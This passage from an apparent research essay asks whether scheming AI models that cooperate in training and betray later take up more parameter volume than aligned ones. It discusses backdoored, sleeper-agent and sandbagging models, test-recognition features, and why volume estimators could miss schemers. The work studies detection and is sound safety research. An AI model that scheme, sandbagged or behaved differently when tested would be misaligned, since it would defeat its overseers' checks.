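The learner predicts each label using the posterior, then updates on the correct answer. Error is measured in bits, so giving the correct label a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten. C is a description length based on volume:

C = log₂ (volume of the whole parameter space / volume of settings that match w* to within ε on every possible input)

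Suppose some w* predicts every label perfectly, C is 1,000 bits and ε is negligible. The learner can then give the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, however strange the inputs are.

The volume in this formula is smaller than the low-loss volume used for the LLC. If w* fits the training data perfectly, every network that matches w* on all inputs also fits the data, but many networks that fit the data differ from w* on other inputs. C is therefore larger than the description length based on training loss alone. Bushnaq's essay suggests that C would be smaller, but this appears to be a slip. Excluding inputs that will never occur can reduce C. But if we excluded every real opportunity to take power, the formula could no longer distinguish a schemer from an aligned model.

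The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits to specify, and a proxy that gives the same answers in training takes 900. At the end of training, the posterior favors the proxy by about 2^100 to 1. The learner incurs a loss of about 100 bits on the first input where the rules differ, and the posterior switches to the intended rule only after that.

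A single large mistake like this is well within the bound. It may not matter much in an image classifier, but one successful betrayal by a schemer could be a disaster. The learner in the theorem also keeps updating, whereas a deployed network with fixed weights could repeat the same mistake every time.

Bushnaq leaves open how closely a prior over parameters resembles a prior over programs. With enough time and memory, a program can simulate any network, so learning over programs should do almost as well as learning over networks. The reverse is probably false for some architectures. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, but Bushnaq has not been able to prove it. One obstacle is that unused parameters must not affect the computation, whatever their values. The free-goal argument depends on a similar condition, because a schemer's goal parameters add volume only if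 changing them doesn't affect its good behavior in training.

### Is betrayal too abrupt for a neural network?

Belrose and Pope object that a schemer would have to switch abruptly to betrayal, while neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases* gives this objection as an example of how knowing about such biases could support a safety argument.

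The argument is most persuasive for situations that the training data don't cover. Ordinary training never rewards betrayal, so a network that extends its past behavior smoothly should keep cooperating.

However, most of the evidence concerns low-level inputs. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) note that researchers had observed the bias mainly in theoretical models and simplified experiments, and propose ways to measure it in modern image classifiers. It is less clear what counts as a small change to a language model's input. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one word, but a useful model has to respond to them very differently. A commenter on AISafety.info's page was not persuaded that betrayal is high-frequency, because it isn't obvious how to build high-level concepts from low-frequency pieces. The commenter found this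 claim about as vague as claims that maximizing utility has a short description.

A function can also change abruptly with the raw inputs but be simple in terms of features the network has already learned. For example, sin(100πt) completes 50 waves as t goes from 0 to 1. A network that receives only t has to learn this rapid oscillation, but if an earlier layer already computes sin(100πt) for another purpose, the network needs just one more weight to output it.

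For a language model, the feature might be whether it is being tested. Pretraining could teach a model to recognize tests because this helps it predict text about them, and a simple threshold could then turn the feature into a change of behavior. An aligned model may have the same feature, so the parameters that compute it need not favor either kind of model. This answers the objection that the change is too abrupt, but ordinary training still never rewards connecting the feature to betrayal.

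Like the balance and sensitivity measures discussed earlier, frequency measures that average over all inputs barely change when betrayal is rare. If a function outputs 1 on one input in a million and −1 on the rest, and we split it into waves, the constant part accounts for all but about four millionths of its energy (its average squared value).

Another reply is that one fixed goal can produce both behaviors. A chess program may give up a piece in one position and capture one in the next, and both moves follow from the same search for a win. Similarly, a model that plans how to get the most paperclips in the long run could cooperate while supervised and betray its developers later, without a separate rule for when to switch. This reply assumes that the network plans towards a goal. If its behavior is instead a collection of habits learned in training, as Belrose and Pope expect, no such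 plan would produce the betrayal, and their argument is stronger.

CoinRun doesn't settle this disagreement. The agent failed when the coin moved because it kept doing what it had done in training, whereas a schemer has to start doing something different.

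## Can the volumes of scheming and aligned models be compared in practice?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the local volume or LLC of a deceptive model with that of a matched honest one. Scherlis and Belrose only hope that their estimator will eventually help to detect backdoors and scheming, and other methods did better in EleutherAI's trial on deliberately misaligned models. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, used the free-energy formula to show that a Bayesian learner could prefer a simple misaligned solution to a complex aligned one while data are scarce, even if the misaligned solution has a higher loss. They had no measured values to put into the formula. Estan Ruiz, in *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, proposes tracking the LLC of language models through safety fine-tuning. *The Geometry of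 Forgetting* reports LLCs for parts of language models after "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge. That is a related problem, since the knowledge may only be suppressed.

### Measurements on backdoored models

The closest evidence comes from backdoored networks, which behave normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses them as a stand-in for deceptive models.

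*Interpreting Complexity* fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model, on children's stories mixed with a few "trojans", which paired trigger phrases with odd completions. It used the noisy sampling method of Lau and colleagues but recorded the rise in loss separately for each input. The four trojans scored between 270 and 364, while seven ordinary passages scored between 170 and 217. The two groups' losses before sampling overlapped, so the scores did not just reflect how hard each text was to predict.

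This compares inputs within one model, and it requires having the trigger. The LLC of the whole model could easily miss a trojan, because the loss is an average over all the data. If only one example in a million is a trojan, a rise in loss on that example raises the average by only a millionth as much.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the loss curves more sharply around backdoored image classifiers than around a clean one. They attribute this to the backdoored networks having to learn the triggered images as well as the ordinary ones. Across eight kinds of backdoor, the largest curvature was between 514 and 718. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), the same group had mostly removed four of these backdoors by fine-tuning the whole network on a small set of clean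 images, after which the largest curvature was below 5. However, accuracy on ordinary images also fell by about four to seven percentage points, so the fine-tuning changed more than the backdoor.

Other results point the opposite way. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that most backdoored models were at relatively flat points for ordinary images. *CLIBE* (2024) measured text classifiers after perturbing their weights and found that the backdoored ones were flatter than the clean ones.

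Curvature also depends on how the backdoor gets into the network. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), backdoors written directly into the weights produced less curvature than backdoors trained in with poisoned data. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, cite a difference of up to a hundredfold. They also argue that curvature can't reveal poisoning in linear regression, where it depends only on the inputs and not on their labels. Slightly altering a few inputs and mislabeling them therefore barely changes it.

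The largest curvature is a poor guide to volume because it describes one direction out of millions. Raising the curvature a hundredfold in one direction makes the region ten times narrower there, which reduces its volume by one order of magnitude. In a network with 10 million parameters, lowering the curvature by 1% in all the other directions would increase the volume by more than 20,000 orders of magnitude.

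*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a different test, in which adding random noise to the weights of deliberately underperforming models often raised their scores. Noise also helped "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, but it never helped when the password was present. The noise presumably disrupted the hiding before it disrupted the ability, which suggests that fewer nearby weight settings preserve the hiding than preserve the ability. The test wouldn't transfer directly to a schemer that already does its best in training, because such a model has no hidden ability for noise to reveal.

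### Which networks count as schemers?

Local volume depends on a set of inputs and a tolerance, and both are hard to choose here. The inputs would have to include convincing opportunities for betrayal, because a schemer that recognized the test would behave well and be counted as aligned. Choosing inputs is easier for a backdoored model, because researchers know the trigger and can include it.

A loose tolerance can group schemers with aligned models. Suppose an aligned model and a schemer differ on only one input in a million, where the aligned model cooperates with probability 0.999 and the schemer with probability 0.001. The KL divergence on that input is about 6.9 nats, so the average over all inputs is 0.0000069 nats. That is less than a thousandth of the 0.01 cutoff that Scherlis and Belrose usually use, so the schemer could fall within the aligned model's neighborhood.

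A cutoff strict enough to separate scheming models from aligned ones would also exclude aligned models that word their ordinary answers slightly differently, so it would measure one model instead of the whole aligned class. Researchers could use a loose cutoff for ordinary inputs and a strict one for opportunities to betray, but they would still need a set of convincing opportunities.

Local measurements also miss regions separate from the one being measured. Changing a schemer's goal from paperclips to staples might require passing through parameter settings where the network doesn't work, in which case each goal has its own region. Suppose schemers have a 50-bit advantage, as in the estimate based on Carlsmith's figures, and it comes entirely from their having 2^50 separate regions, each as large as the aligned model's. A measurement around one schemer would then show no advantage.

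Finally, a model that researchers train to deceive may have a smaller volume than one that comes to scheme by itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that sleeper agents, language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input, tend to memorize the examples used to train this behavior. Storing those examples takes up parameters, and a schemer that worked out its strategy from general knowledge wouldn't need to store them.

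### Fifteen orders of magnitude

Fifty bits is about 15 orders of magnitude. The estimated volume of Pythia 31M corresponds to 360 million orders of magnitude, so detecting a difference of 15 would require an accuracy of about one part in 24 million. An error of one part in a million in the radius would be enough to hide the difference. Even with the larger figure of 10^150, which treats the 50 parameters as ordinary ones, the estimate would have to be accurate to one part in 2.4 million.

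Current estimates are far less accurate than this. Scherlis and Belrose found that the values from individual directions vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so the largest value nearly determines their average. For the clean ConvNeXt network, one outlier among 1,000 directions dominated the estimate made without a preconditioner.

The LLC gives more manageable numbers. With a million data points, 50 bits correspond to an LLC difference of about 2.5. But existing LLC estimates for large language models are too unreliable in absolute terms to detect such a small gap, and a difference of 0.000035 in average training loss would cancel it.

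### Would the errors cancel?

Comparing two nearly identical networks might remove much of the error. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the same model into a schemer and an aligned model, then measure both along the same random directions. If the estimator missed volume in the directions they share, it would miss that volume for both.

The basic estimator would also miss most of the difference. Suppose both regions are ellipsoids with N axes, and the schemer's is 1,000 times wider along ten of them and the same along the rest. The true ratio of their volumes is 1,000^10, or 10^30. By the earlier formula for ellipsoids, 1/r² in a typical random direction is the average of 1/R² over the axes, where r is the distance to the edge and R is the length of an axis. If the ten axes were typical before, widening them removes about ten of the N equal shares of this average, which increases r by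 a factor of roughly 1 + 5/N. The estimated volume is proportional to r^N, so the estimator would give a ratio of about e⁵, or 150, instead of 10^30, even though its errors in the shared directions canceled.

A preconditioner could recover the missing volume by sampling more often along those ten axes, but the comparison would then depend on how well the preconditioner found those axes. Scherlis and Belrose similarly worry that an overly sophisticated preconditioner could favor one network over another, so they always show the basic estimate too.

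If researchers knew which parameters held the goal, they could vary only those. This would avoid the enormous volumes that the two models share, though it would miss cases where a change elsewhere in the network compensates for a change in the goal. In a toy network, researchers can choose which parameters hold the goal.

### A toy experiment

A simulated robot sees one of k objects and has to approach or avoid it. Its network has one goal weight for each object, and a positive weight means "approach". During training, the robot also receives a signal that shows which action its trainers want. The network has m further weights that act as switches. If all of them are positive, the robot obeys the signal whenever there is one. Otherwise, it follows its goal weights. After training, the researchers turn off the signal to see what the robot's goal is.

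A network gets every training example right if all its switches are on, whatever its goal, or if its goal is right for every object. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, we can calculate the volumes exactly by counting sign patterns. Of these, 2^k − 1 combine a wrong goal with obedience, and 2^m have the right goal.

| Goal weights (k) | Switches (m) | Obedient with a wrong goal | Right goal | Wrong-goal share of the volume |
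|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 255 | 16 | 94% |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 64 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 256 | 6% |

The switches represent the reasoning that leads a schemer to cooperate for now. With the number of switches fixed, the experiment can test whether SGD finds each kind of network in proportion to its volume. It can't show how many extra parameters a real schemer would need, because the researchers choose the number of switches.

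To do that, the researchers would replace the on-off rules with smooth ones, so that gradients exist, and train perhaps 1,000 networks for each row from random starting weights. The results could differ greatly from the table. Suppose SGD corrected the goal weights quickly and hardly moved the switches. With eight goal weights and four switches, a run would end with a wrong goal only if all four switches started on, which would happen in about 6% of runs, although wrong goals fill 94% of the volume. In Scherlis and Belrose's equation, volume would add about 4 bits toward wrong goals, and training would add about 8 bits toward the right one.

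A second version would use an ordinary small network that takes the object and the signal as inputs and has to form any goal by itself. With few objects, guess and check could still estimate the two volumes. The researchers could then apply the local volume and LLC estimators to the trained networks and see whether these estimators gave the same ratio as guess and check. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) is a partial precedent because it derives exact LLCs for small quadratic networks and combines them with measurements to study competing solutions with near-zero loss.

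In this version, a network that only copies the signal might have no goal. To check, the researchers could show it pairs of objects without the signal and see whether its choices follow a consistent ranking, much as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. For this test, the network would have to take two objects as input, and training would have to include such pairs, always with the signal.

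The volume argument would gain support if the share of wrong goals rose and fell with their share of the volume as k and m changed, especially if this held for several optimizers and initial weight scales. If training favored the right goal by the same 8 bits in every case, volume would still decide the outcome whenever the volumes differed by much more than that. But if the share of wrong goals stayed near 6% no matter how many goal weights the researchers added, volume would be a bad predictor for these networks.

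The ordinary networks could also weaken the argument if, as Belrose and Pope expect, they don't keep their goals in a separate place. Even if SGD followed volume closely, changing such a network's goal would usually also disrupt its obedience to the signal, so schemers would gain little extra volume from being able to have many different goals.
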